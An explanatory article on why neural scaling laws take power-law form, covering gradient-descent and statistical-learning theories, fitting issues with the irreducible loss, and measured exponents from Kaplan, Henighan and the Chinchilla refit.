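# Why Neural Scaling Laws Are Power Laws: The Theories and Their Tests

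## What scaling laws are and what a theory of them must explain

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to its number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Across many kinds of network and data, the error falls roughly as a power of each of these quantities, so every tenfold increase in one of them removes about the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. Companies that build large language models use these formulas to choose a model's size and forecast its performance before paying for the training run. Researchers still disagree about why the formulas are power laws.

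### The network, the data and the loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number, N, of adjustable constants called parameters. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by a table of parameters, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes the result on. Width is the length of the list, and depth is the number of layers. Doubling the depth roughly doubles N, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it, because both sides of each table grow.

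A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D stands for the number of tokens it processes in training. Its task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. The last layer gives every token i in the vocabulary a score z_i, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The exponentials make the probabilities positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The cross-entropy loss for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 1/2, 4.6 if it was 1/100, and zero if it was 1.

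Training lowers the average penalty, or loss, by gradient descent. For each batch of text, the computer calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Language models usually go through their data once, so more data also means more steps. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) estimates that such a run takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

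Scaling laws describe the test loss, the average penalty on text that played no part in training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call it the single most important measurement of any machine learning system, and point out how odd its regularity is. One would expect it to depend in some unknowable way on dozens of design choices, yet within one family of architectures it follows a simple function of N, D and C. (This holds for well-tuned networks: Barkeshli and colleagues define the loss at a given N and D as the best result over a sweep of learning rates, batch sizes and similar settings.)

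The test loss does not fall to zero, because text is partly random. If the text were a record of fair coin tosses, no model could do better than a probability of 1/2 for each toss, so the loss would stop at 0.69. Real text is less random than that, but a sentence can usually continue in several ways. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) split the cross-entropy into the entropy of the data, which measures how random the data are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. They identify the entropy with the irreducible loss E, which the loss approaches with unlimited resources, and the divergence with the reducible loss, L − E. This assumes that an infinitely large network with infinite data could match the true distribution exactly.

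A floor fitted to a loss curve describes a family of models, and it does not always measure randomness in the data. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simplified versions of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, on a task that required averaging two labelled items in the input. The answer contained no randomness, yet the loss levelled off above zero as they added layers. They trace the plateau to an error that all layers share. The task required attention, the operation that weighs the items against each other, to put exactly half its weight on each of the two items and none on the rest, which its smooth softmax weights can only approximate.

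### The formula and its floor

The most common way to write the law for both resources together is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

where A and B are positive constants and α_N and α_D are the scaling exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made this form standard in 2022. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, list others in current use, among them one that raises the whole sum of power laws to an additional power. Barkeshli and colleagues object that the additive form often fits much worse than the alternatives and has no strong theoretical basis; they prefer to fit the loss against one resource at a time, with separate constants for each value of the other. (They write α_D for the exponent in N at fixed D, which the formula above calls α_N.) Even the additive form implies that such one-resource curves have floors of their own. With N fixed and D growing without limit,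 the loss levels off at E + A/N^(α_N), above E.

Take a single resource X, which may be N, D or C, and write the reducible loss as L − E = A·X^(−α). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(L − E) = log A − α·log X

which is a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. The converse also holds, as Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, note: a constant slope on such axes integrates to a power law, so the two descriptions are equivalent. But they are descriptions of L − E. The total loss L curves on the same axes, because its slope at any point is −α·(L − E)/L, the true exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible. The table works this out for an invented network family with a floor of 2 and a true exponent of 1/3.

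| Resource X | Total loss L | Reducible loss L − 2 | Exponent read off L since the row above | Exponent read off L − 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | | |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.195 | 0.333 |
| 64 | 3 | 1 | 0.138 | 0.333 |
| 512 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.333 |
| 4,096 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.051 | 0.333 |

A line fitted to the second column over a short range would look like a good power law but have the wrong exponent. In real data, Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can easily make the fitted exponent more than two times too small. Setting the floor too high makes the exponent too large. Subtracting 2.2 instead of 2 turns the last step of the table into a sixfold drop, with an apparent exponent of 0.86.

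Nobody observes the floor, E, directly, and fits do not determine it well. According to *Skaling* (2026), the other constants shift to absorb an error in E. The paper proposes fitting the differences in loss between pairs of runs, in which E cancels, and this reduced most of the additive formula's extrapolation errors. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. Extrapolated far beyond the measured range, these curves gave compute requirements for the same loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. A theory's match with one published exponent is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

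### What an exponent costs

Solving the power law for X shows that halving the reducible loss requires multiplying the resource by 2^(1/α). This factor is 2 at α = 1, 8 at α = 1/3, and about 4,200 at α = 0.083.

The last value comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which measured the loss of the Pythia language models, a public series trained on the same text at different sizes. The mean loss of the six smallest models fell with N at that exponent. The paper left out the seventh, which did not fit the curve. The fit included no floor, so 0.083 is an exponent of the total loss, and by the table's arithmetic the exponent of the reducible loss must be larger. The factor of 4,200 is an extrapolation, since these six models ran from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers), a factor of about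 340.

Compute is dearer still, because it pays for both resources. If C is proportional to ND, the best split keeps the two reducible terms in a constant proportion, and the exponent for compute becomes

α_C = α_N·α_D / (α_N + α_D)

If the parameter and data exponents are both 1/3, the compute exponent α_C is 1/6, and halving the reducible loss takes eight times the parameters and eight times the data, or 64 times the compute.

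### How exponentials add up to a power law

The elementary theory of gradient descent would not lead one to expect power laws. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, and each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by a fixed matrix, I − ηH, where η is the step size and H is the matrix of curvatures (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). Along a principal direction with curvature λ, the distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. The loss is proportional to the square of the distance, so after t steps this direction contributes a loss proportional to (1 − ηλ)^(2t), or very nearly e^(−rt) with the rate r = 2ηλ.

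The exponential e^(−rt) has a slope of −rt on log-log axes. Because this slope keeps steepening as t grows, an exponential is not a power law over any range. Halving an exponential takes a fixed number of additional steps, whatever its current value, whereas halving a power law takes a number proportional to the steps already taken.

A network has a great many directions, however, and their rates differ enormously. Let w(r) be the density of the initial reducible loss over rates, so that w(r)dr is the part that sits in components with rates between r and r + dr. The reducible loss after t steps is then

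R(t) = ∫ w(r)·e^(−rt) dr

with the integral running from 0 to the fastest rate, r_max. Now suppose that w(r) = c·r^(s−1), with s greater than zero. Substituting u = rt pulls the time dependence out in front:

R(t) = c·t^(−s) ∫ u^(s−1)·e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to r_max·t

As t grows, the remaining integral approaches a constant, the gamma function Γ(s), so R(t) approaches c·Γ(s)·t^(−s). The exponent of the loss is s. The assumption about w only has to hold for rates near zero, since the fast components soon become negligible.

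A cruder calculation makes the reason easier to see. At time t, components with decay rates much higher than 1/t have almost vanished, and those with rates much lower than 1/t have barely shrunk. What remains is roughly the total weight at rates below 1/t, which is (c/s)·t^(−s). Zhao and Ren compare the two calculations and find the same exponent, with constants that differ by a factor of Γ(1 + s), about 0.89 for s = 1/3.

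A sum over separate components can replace the integral. In one example, the first component has a weight of 1 and a rate of 1, the second has a weight of 1/2 and a rate of 1/8, the third has 1/4 and 1/64, and so on forever. The sum satisfies R(8t) = R(t)/2 + e^(−8t), where the last term is negligible from t = 1 onward. At t = 1, 8 and 64, the sum is 1.305, 0.653 and 0.326. Training eight times as long halves the loss, which matches a power law with an exponent of 1/3, even though each component decays exponentially. The weights and rates both shrink geometrically along the list, not as power laws. The exponent comes from the relation between them, since each weight is the cube root of its rate.

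Many of the theories reuse this calculation with another quantity in place of t. If a fact turns up in a random token with probability q, the chance that it appears in none of D tokens is (1 − q)^D, or approximately e^(−qD), so D replaces t. Zhao and Ren let the frequency of the k-th fact fall as k^(−ζ) and its importance for the loss as k^(−β), and obtain α_D = (β − 1)/ζ. If both ζ and β are 1.5, the exponent is again 1/3. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), t is training time. The strength of the k-th feature falls as k^(−a) and sets both its rate and its weight, so the exponent is 1 − 1/a, the same formula with β = ζ = a. Peng and colleagues also find it for depth, in networks with a simplified, linear form of attention, where each component of the task converges exponentially with the number of layers.

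In networks with ordinary softmax attention, however, the same researchers found a power law with a different cause. Strong and weak components improved together, and the loss above the plateau fell as one over the depth because each layer acted as a separate predictor and averaging the predictions cancelled part of their individual errors. So a straight line on log-log axes is not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it.

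### What remains to be explained

Lavie and colleagues warn that the power-law form of the curve may partly be an artifact of overly constrained fits. Barkeshli and colleagues tested that form against one rival, an exponential curve with a floor. Their power laws in D had mean squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller than the best such exponentials, and those in N had errors 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. These results rule out a single exponential but not a curve that bends slowly. If the power law is real, the integral above doesn't fully explain it, because the integral gives a power law in the loss only if the density of rates already follows one. Something in the data or the network must produce that density.

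*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) contrasts two accounts of what sets the exponent. In the first, the loss inherits its power law from power laws in the data, so predicting the exponent requires measuring the statistics of language. In the second, generic mechanisms of the network fix the exponent. For example, *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives an exponent of 1/3 in training time from softmax and cross-entropy alone, for cases where one outcome is nearly certain. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of any modern language model on natural text. Their own theory covers only the exponent for data. Simon and colleagues, writing two months later and aware of that work, say of what sets the exponent, "We still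 do not know."

A theory should also predict where the law fails. The sum of exponentials is a power law only as long as slower components remain. If the list above ended after six entries, the slowest rate would be 1/32,768, and the loss would drop exponentially after roughly 32,768 steps. Other theories put the break elsewhere, or predict a change of slope where one bottleneck gives way to another. Where the law fails is the most useful of the three questions for telling the theories apart, because a theory that predicts the location in advance can be shown to be wrong.

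## Learning curves in statistics and statistical physics before 2017

Long before large language models existed, statisticians derived power laws for learning curves, which plot a model's error against D, the number of training examples. In the simplest problems the exponent α_D is 1, so ten times the data cuts the reducible loss to a tenth, a much faster improvement than language models show.

### What a parameter costs

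If the data come from a known family of probability distributions with K unknown parameters, the reducible loss of a good learner after D examples is about K/(2D). K is 1 for a coin with an unknown bias and would be N for a network of exactly the right form.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, derive this from the total loss over all D examples, and credit the general proof to Rissanen and to Clarke and Barron. Their learner is Bayesian. It starts with a prior probability P(θ) for every setting θ of the parameters, predicts each example by averaging over the settings, and then raises the probability of the settings that predicted well. Compared with a predictor that knew the true setting from the start, its total extra loss is approximately

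G(D) = −ln ∫ P(θ)·e^(−D·κ(θ)) dθ

Here κ(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the one for θ, which is the average extra loss per example from using θ. When D is large, only settings close to the truth contribute. There κ is quadratic, as a loss is near its minimum, so the integrand is a bell-shaped bump whose width in each of the K directions shrinks as 1/√D. Its volume is proportional to D^(−K/2), and therefore

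G(D) ≈ (K/2)·ln D + constant

The extra loss on the next example is G(D + 1) − G(D) = (K/2)·ln(1 + 1/D), which is very nearly K/(2D). After 100 tosses of the coin, the learner's loss on the next toss is about 0.005 above the floor.

Rissanen derived the logarithm from data compression. A compressed file has to contain the parameter values as well as the data, with each parameter written to the precision the data can support. Since D examples determine a parameter to within about 1/√D, each parameter takes ½·log₂ D bits, and K parameters take (K/2)·log₂ D bits.

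The integral for G is a sum of decaying exponentials, like the one that produces a power law in training time. If we group the settings by their κ, the density near zero is proportional to κ^(K/2 − 1), and the integral falls as D^(−K/2). But here the loss is the rate at which the integral's logarithm falls with D, which is K/(2D), so its exponent is 1 for every K.

The parameter count K can overstate or understate how hard a model is to learn. If some parameters are redundant, a smaller effective dimension replaces K. Bialek and colleagues give an opposite example, a family with a single parameter θ in which the probability of x between 0 and 2π is proportional to e^(−sin θx). At large θ the probability oscillates so fast with x that some wrong value of θ puts almost every observed point near a peak and fits better than the true value. If the prior allows a wide enough range of θ, the learner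 may never see enough data to reach the 1/(2D) curve.

### Smooth functions of many variables

Often the unknown is a whole function, about which we know only that it is smooth. Take noisy measurements of a function of d coordinates that has s derivatives. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that the best achievable error falls as D^(−s/(2s+d)), so the squared error falls as

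D^(−2s/(2s+d))

When the noise is Gaussian, the reducible log loss is proportional to the squared error and has the same exponent.

A rough argument gives the same formula. Divide the input space into K equal cells and fit a simple polynomial in each. The cells have sides proportional to K^(−1/d), and the squared error from detail that the polynomials cannot follow is proportional to K^(−2s/d). Estimating the polynomials from noisy data costs an amount proportional to K/D, by the law for a fixed number of parameters. The total is

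A·K^(−2s/d) + B·K/D

Increasing K shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. The K that best balances them grows as D^(d/(2s+d)), and both terms then fall at Stone's rate. The table gives the result for functions with two derivatives.

| Coordinates d | Exponent α_D for s = 2 | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times |
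| 100 | 0.038 | 67 million times |

Even a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 coordinates. Greater smoothness can offset the high dimension, but at d = 100 the function needs 50 derivatives for the exponent to reach 1/2. Networks learn from much larger images, so either the functions they learn are far more regular than this or the images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

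### Teachers, students and sudden learning

Another branch of statistics produced guarantees that hold for any distribution of inputs. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues summarize the theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which measures the flexibility of a class of models by V, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error after training on D examples is at most about V/D if the class contains the true rule. Otherwise it exceeds the best error in the class by at most about √(V/D). These guarantees give no useful limit on the error when D is smaller than V, but experimenters had trained networks to read handwritten digits with fewer examples than weights. Other researchers had fitted measured curves with different formulas, including exponentials.

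Physicists calculated the typical case instead of the worst case, and some of their curves had exponents other than 1 and 1/2. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992), a network learns a rule from random examples. In the simplest version, which *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* describes, the rule is itself a network of the same architecture, called the teacher, and the network that learns it is called the student. Both may be perceptrons, single-layer networks that multiply each input by a weight, add the results and output the sign of the sum. The error ε is the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new input.

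A temperature T sets how random training is. At T = 0, training is equally likely to produce any student that answers all D training examples correctly. The physicists then let D and the number of weights N grow with the ratio D/N fixed, as they would with the number of atoms and the energy of a gas.

If the weights can take any value, we can find the curve by counting the students that answer every example correctly. The share of students with an error near ε is roughly proportional to ε^N, since all N weights must be close to the teacher's. A student with error ε answers all D examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^D, or about e^(−εD). The number of remaining students with error near ε is therefore roughly proportional to ε^N·e^(−εD), which is largest at ε = N/D, so the error falls gradually, again with an exponent of 1. *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, by Sompolinsky,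 Tishby and Seung, reports more generally that the error falls as the inverse of the number of examples whenever the training error is a smooth function of continuous weights.

Weights that can only be +1 or −1 change the result completely. A student with j wrong weights out of N has an error of

ε = (1/π)·arccos(1 − 2j/N)

When N = 100, every imperfect student fails on at least 6.4% of inputs, the error from one wrong weight. About 2.5 × 10^17 students have 15 wrong weights, each with an error of about 25%. On average, about 53,000 of these still agree with all the training data after 100 examples, and about 0.00000001 after 200. Repeating the calculation for every j in the limit of large N, Haussler and colleagues find that all imperfect students are ruled out once D/N exceeds 1.448. Their bound on the error is still about 25% just below that ratio and zero just above it.

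*The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* proved the jump for D/N = 2.0821, and Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, lowered the proven threshold to 1.44797. The true value is probably lower. The replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, gives 1.245, which agrees with computer searches through all students for N up to 32. Averages overstate the number of survivors in a typical run because similar students tend to survive or fail together. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound guarantees perfect learning only when D is of the order of N^(3/2).

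The learning curve depends on the true rule as well as on the class of models. In another example from Haussler and colleagues, there are N binary variables, and each rule answers yes only if every variable in a particular subset equals 1. If the correct answer is always yes, each random example eliminates about half of the variables that could still belong to the subset, so about ten examples suffice for 1,024 variables. If the correct answer is always no, the bound on the error declines slowly, roughly as a power law.

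The student can represent all these rules exactly. Seung and colleagues also treated rules that no student can represent exactly, but their two approximations generally failed to predict the shape of the learning curve for those rules. Nobody supposes that a language model's architecture contains the exact rule that generates text, so this harder case is also the more relevant one.

### Measured curves and early extrapolation

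Meanwhile, experimenters looked for regularities directly. Ahmad and Tesauro (1988), in *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks*, asked how many training patterns a problem of a given size requires. They trained perceptrons on the majority function, which outputs 1 if most of the inputs are on. A perceptron with equal weights computes this function, so the task is a teacher–student problem with that perceptron as the teacher. They could partly analyse this small task by hand, and it showed many of the features of generalization seen in multilayer networks on large, difficult tasks.

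Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to avoid training poor classifiers on a whole database. Their method uses a theoretically motivated learning curve to predict how well a classifier will do, and they demonstrated it on single-layer and multilayer networks. It estimates the error at which the curve levels off and the rate at which the curve approaches that error, which correspond to the floor E and the exponent α_D.

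For example, suppose a classifier has error rates of 9%, 6% and 4.5% after 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 examples. The improvement halves with each fourfold increase in data, so the exponent is 1/2, the floor is 3%, and the forecast for 64,000 examples is 3.75%. If the third measurement had been 4.6%, only 0.1 percentage points higher, the same calculation would put the exponent at 0.55 and the floor at 3.4%, almost 0.4 points higher.

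Extrapolation is necessary because learning curves can cross. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, points out that the better of two classifiers on a small sample may be the worse one on a large sample. It also covers curves on which more data makes performance worse.

### Predictive information

The theories so far treat parametric families, smooth functions and perceptrons separately. Bialek and colleagues put the first two into one framework by starting from the data. Let S(D) be the entropy of a sequence of D observations, and write

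S(D) = E·D + S₁(D)

The first term is the irreducible randomness, E per observation. The second, which Bialek and colleagues call the predictive information, grows more slowly than D and equals the information that D observations give about the whole future of the sequence. An ideal predictor's expected loss on the next observation is S(D + 1) − S(D), so its learning curve, the reducible part of that loss, is S₁(D + 1) − S₁(D), the slope of the predictive information.

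They illustrated the possible cases with three simulated chains of a billion spins, which are binary variables that tend to align with one another. In the first chain, only neighbours interacted, always with the same strength, so there was nothing to learn and S₁ stayed constant. In the second, the strength was redrawn every 400,000 spins, so a predictor had one number to learn in each stretch, and S₁ grew logarithmically. In the third, distant spins interacted too, with strengths that were again redrawn and were typically weaker at longer range. Longer sequences kept revealing weaker interactions, and S₁ grew as a power law.

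| Predictive information S₁(D) | Example | Reducible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant for large D | Spins with one fixed interaction | Falls faster than 1/D |
| (K/2)·ln D | K unknown parameters | K/(2D) |
| Proportional to D^ν, with ν between 0 and 1 | Endlessly many parameters, learned in ever finer detail | Proportional to D^(−(1−ν)) |

The third row follows from the integral for G if models close to the truth are extremely rare. Suppose their density at divergence κ falls as e^(−B/κ^μ) as κ approaches 0, which is faster than any power of κ. The integrand is then e^(−B/κ^μ − Dκ), which peaks at κ proportional to D^(−1/(μ+1)). Substituting this value makes G proportional to D^(μ/(μ+1)), and the slope of G gives a loss with α_D = 1/(μ+1).

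Bialek and colleagues worked out one case in full, learning a smooth probability distribution over an interval. Their prior penalizes steep slopes in the distribution's logarithm, which gives μ = 1, predictive information proportional to √D and a loss proportional to 1/√D. The learner in effect divides the interval into a number of bins proportional to √D, so K/(2D) also scales as 1/√D. Stone's formula gives the same exponent of 1/2, with d = 1 and s = 1/2, because functions drawn from this prior are as rough as a Brownian path, which counts as half a derivative. For higher dimensions, they offered only a heuristic argument that the amount to learn decreases with smoothness and increases with dimension.

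### Why the theory did not give the small exponents

By 2001, theory could explain why a smooth power law might appear and how its exponent could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. There was also tentative evidence that language belonged to the power-law class. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, a shorter paper on the same ideas, reports power-law growth in Claude Shannon's classic experiment on how well people predict English text and in later analyses of large text collections. Linguists know this idea as Hilberg's hypothesis. But those measurements track how uncertainty falls as a passage gets longer, and a network's loss need not fall the same way as its training set grows.

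The formulas had free constants, so they could not predict exponents without further measurements. An α_D of 0.1 requires μ = 9, but the theory does not determine μ for text. The cell argument's formula for scaling with parameters, α_N = 2s/d, has the same problem. The exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models would fit one derivative (s) and 24 dimensions (d), or two derivatives and 48 dimensions. Without independent measurements of s and d, the formula can only be fitted to the exponent after it is measured.

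The earlier theories also gave the wrong dependence on model size for large networks. In K/(2D) and the perceptron's N/D, adding parameters raises the error, because the model already contains the truth and each new parameter must also be estimated. In the cell argument, adding parameters lowers the error until K reaches its best value for a given D, then raises it. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues made standard, the data term does not grow with N, so a larger network is always better, if only slightly. Deep networks do show a 1/D law when data are plentiful relative to their size, but the measured curves for language mostly lie outside that regime. Bialek and colleagues had already suggested that in many real tasks the effective number of parameters may be so large that no practical amount of data reaches the K/(2D) regime.

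Their classification also helps interpret small exponents. If α_D is 0.1, the predictive information grows as D^0.9, so doubling the data multiplies it by 1.87. This growth is close to proportional, and in their theory a problem is too complex to learn if its predictive information grows in proportion to the data.

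## Measured scaling laws and the irreducible loss, from 2017

Most earlier theories gave learning curves an exponent of 1/2 or 1. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured modern networks and found much smaller exponents, mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. They used about 50 years of graphics-processor time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they took subsets of the training data, each about twice as large as the last. They searched for the best network size for each subset and plotted the lowest error against the subset's size, D.

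Searching over network sizes affects the measured exponent. In German-to-English translation, networks of two fixed sizes had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30, but their errors levelled off as they ran out of capacity. When the network grew with the data, the power law held over a wider range of dataset sizes, with an exponent of only 0.128.

Changing the network's design or training algorithm had little effect on the exponent. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time, both had an α_D of about 0.066 in predicting words. In predicting characters, a different training algorithm lowered the loss by about 5% but moved the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. Hestness and colleagues concluded that the exponent probably depends on the task or its data. It also depends on the measure of error, so a theory has to specify which error it predicts. The error rate of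 their image classifiers fell with an exponent of 0.31 if only the first guess counted, and 0.49 if any of the top five guesses did.

Hestness et al. (2017) expected every learning curve to begin near random guessing and end at a floor. Their image classifiers did no better than guessing until they had about 25 images per class. The floor appeared only in toy problems, so the exponents they reported for real tasks with networks that grew with the training set are for the total error, with no floor subtracted.

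### Language models without a floor

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied all three resources. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only one resource limited the network, the total loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

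L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

where C is in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 operations each) and the network has the best size for that compute. The large constants depend on how the text is divided into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Doubling N lowers the loss by 5%. The shape of the network mattered little: one with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48.

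These formulas let the loss fall toward zero, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that it must level off at some minimum above zero. They saw no sign of levelling off and did not know the minimum. The formulas also contradicted one another at large scale. Compute-optimal training used data that grew only as about C^0.26, too slowly for L(D) to fall as fast as L(C). The two predictions crossed at around 10^12 parameters and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). Kaplan and colleagues suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, but warned that the scale of the crossing was uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

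### Images, video and mathematics

Later that year, Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on other kinds of data, where many of the loss curves visibly bent towards a floor. The table lists their exponents for the reducible loss next to the earlier exponents for the total loss. Where the table lists two floors, the first comes from the fit in N and the second from the fit in C.

| Data | α_N | α_D | α_C | Floor, nats per token | Source |
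| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation (error rate) | | 0.128 | | none fitted | Hestness and colleagues |
| Text, by word | | 0.066 | | none fitted | Hestness and colleagues |
| Text, by character | | 0.094–0.095 | | none fitted | Hestness and colleagues |
| Image classification (cross-entropy) | | 0.35 | | none fitted | Hestness and colleagues |
| Speech (error rate) | | 0.30 | | none fitted | Hestness and colleagues |
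| Text, by token | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 | none fitted | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | | 0.19 | 3.12, 3.13 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | | 0.16 | 2.64, 2.64 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | | 0.10 | 2.20, 2.21 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Video, compressed | 0.24 | | 0.14 | 1.01, 0.95 | Henighan and colleagues |
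| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | | 0.17 | 0.28, 0.14 | Henighan and colleagues |

The exponents for images shrink as the resolution rises, even with the same architecture and image source. But the best network size grew with compute C at a similar rate for every kind of data, between C^0.64 and C^0.75. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reported exponents of 0.20 to 0.23 for parameters and 0.13 to 0.16 for compute in a later image generator, but its fits again left out the irreducible loss.

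A reliable estimate of the irreducible loss shows how far a model is from the best possible loss. At 8 × 8 pixels, networks with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the fitted entropy. For larger images, the fits imply that lowering the reducible loss to one nat per image is out of reach, since it would take 1.7 × 10^10 petaflop-days at 16 × 16 pixels and 2.7 × 10^26 at 32 × 32. These forecasts are sensitive to small changes in the exponents because the exponents are so small. If the exponent at 32 × 32 were 0.11 instead of 0.10, with the other constant in the fit unchanged, the compute required would be about 1,500 times smaller.

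A model whose loss is close to the irreducible loss may still have useful things to learn. When Henighan and colleagues adapted their 32 × 32 image generators to recognize objects, the classification loss kept falling as a power of N even where the loss for generating images had nearly flattened.

The fitted floors in the mathematics row, 0.28 and 0.14, are not entropies, and neither is the plateau that Peng and colleagues found. The mathematics answers are deterministic and only they counted towards the loss, so the entropy should be zero. The floors may partly reflect a limit on how well the networks extrapolated, because the test problems were harder than the training problems.

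### The best use of compute

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) returned to text and included an irreducible loss in its formula. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers, with up to 16 billion parameters, to find the best split of a fixed amount of compute between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with more than five times the parameters on less than twice the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow by about the same factor. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute.

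The compute exponent follows from the additive formula. Suppose we enlarge N by a small fraction δ while keeping C = 6ND fixed, so that D shrinks by the same fraction. The parameter term A/N^(α_N) falls by a fraction α_N·δ and the data term B/D^(α_D) rises by a fraction α_D·δ. At the best split these changes cancel:

α_N·A/N^(α_N) = α_D·B/D^(α_D)

Hence N^(α_N) is proportional to D^(α_D), and combining this with C = 6ND gives

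N ∝ C^(α_D/(α_N + α_D)) and D ∝ C^(α_N/(α_N + α_D))

Both terms of the reducible loss then fall as N^(−α_N), which is C to the power −α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D). Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and got exponents of 0.347 for parameters and 0.367 for data, so

α_C = (0.347 × 0.367)/(0.347 + 0.367) = 0.127/0.714 = 0.178

Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes 49 times the compute, with 7.4 times the parameters and 6.6 times the tokens.

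The refit was necessary because the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the original losses to within about 0.01 from the colours of the points in a published chart. They left out five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the additive formula to the other 240. It fitted them well, but with different constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded α_D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as they later confirmed.

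| Quantity | Original fit, unrounded | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α_N | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| α_D | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α_C | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Reducible loss at Chinchilla's N and D | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The early stop also explains why the original paper's estimates were implausibly precise. It put the exponent relating N to C between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself used 20, which is also the ratio the refit gives. Each refitted exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, so both are compatible with 1/3, a value that some later fits impose.

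### Why the published exponents disagree

Kaplan and colleagues measured an α_N of 0.076, while the Chinchilla data give 0.35, and much of the difference comes from whether the fit includes a floor for the irreducible loss. Michaud and colleagues had reported an exponent of 0.083 for six Pythia models. When Barkeshli and colleagues added a floor to the fit for the same models, the exponent nearly doubled and the mean squared error fell almost tenfold.

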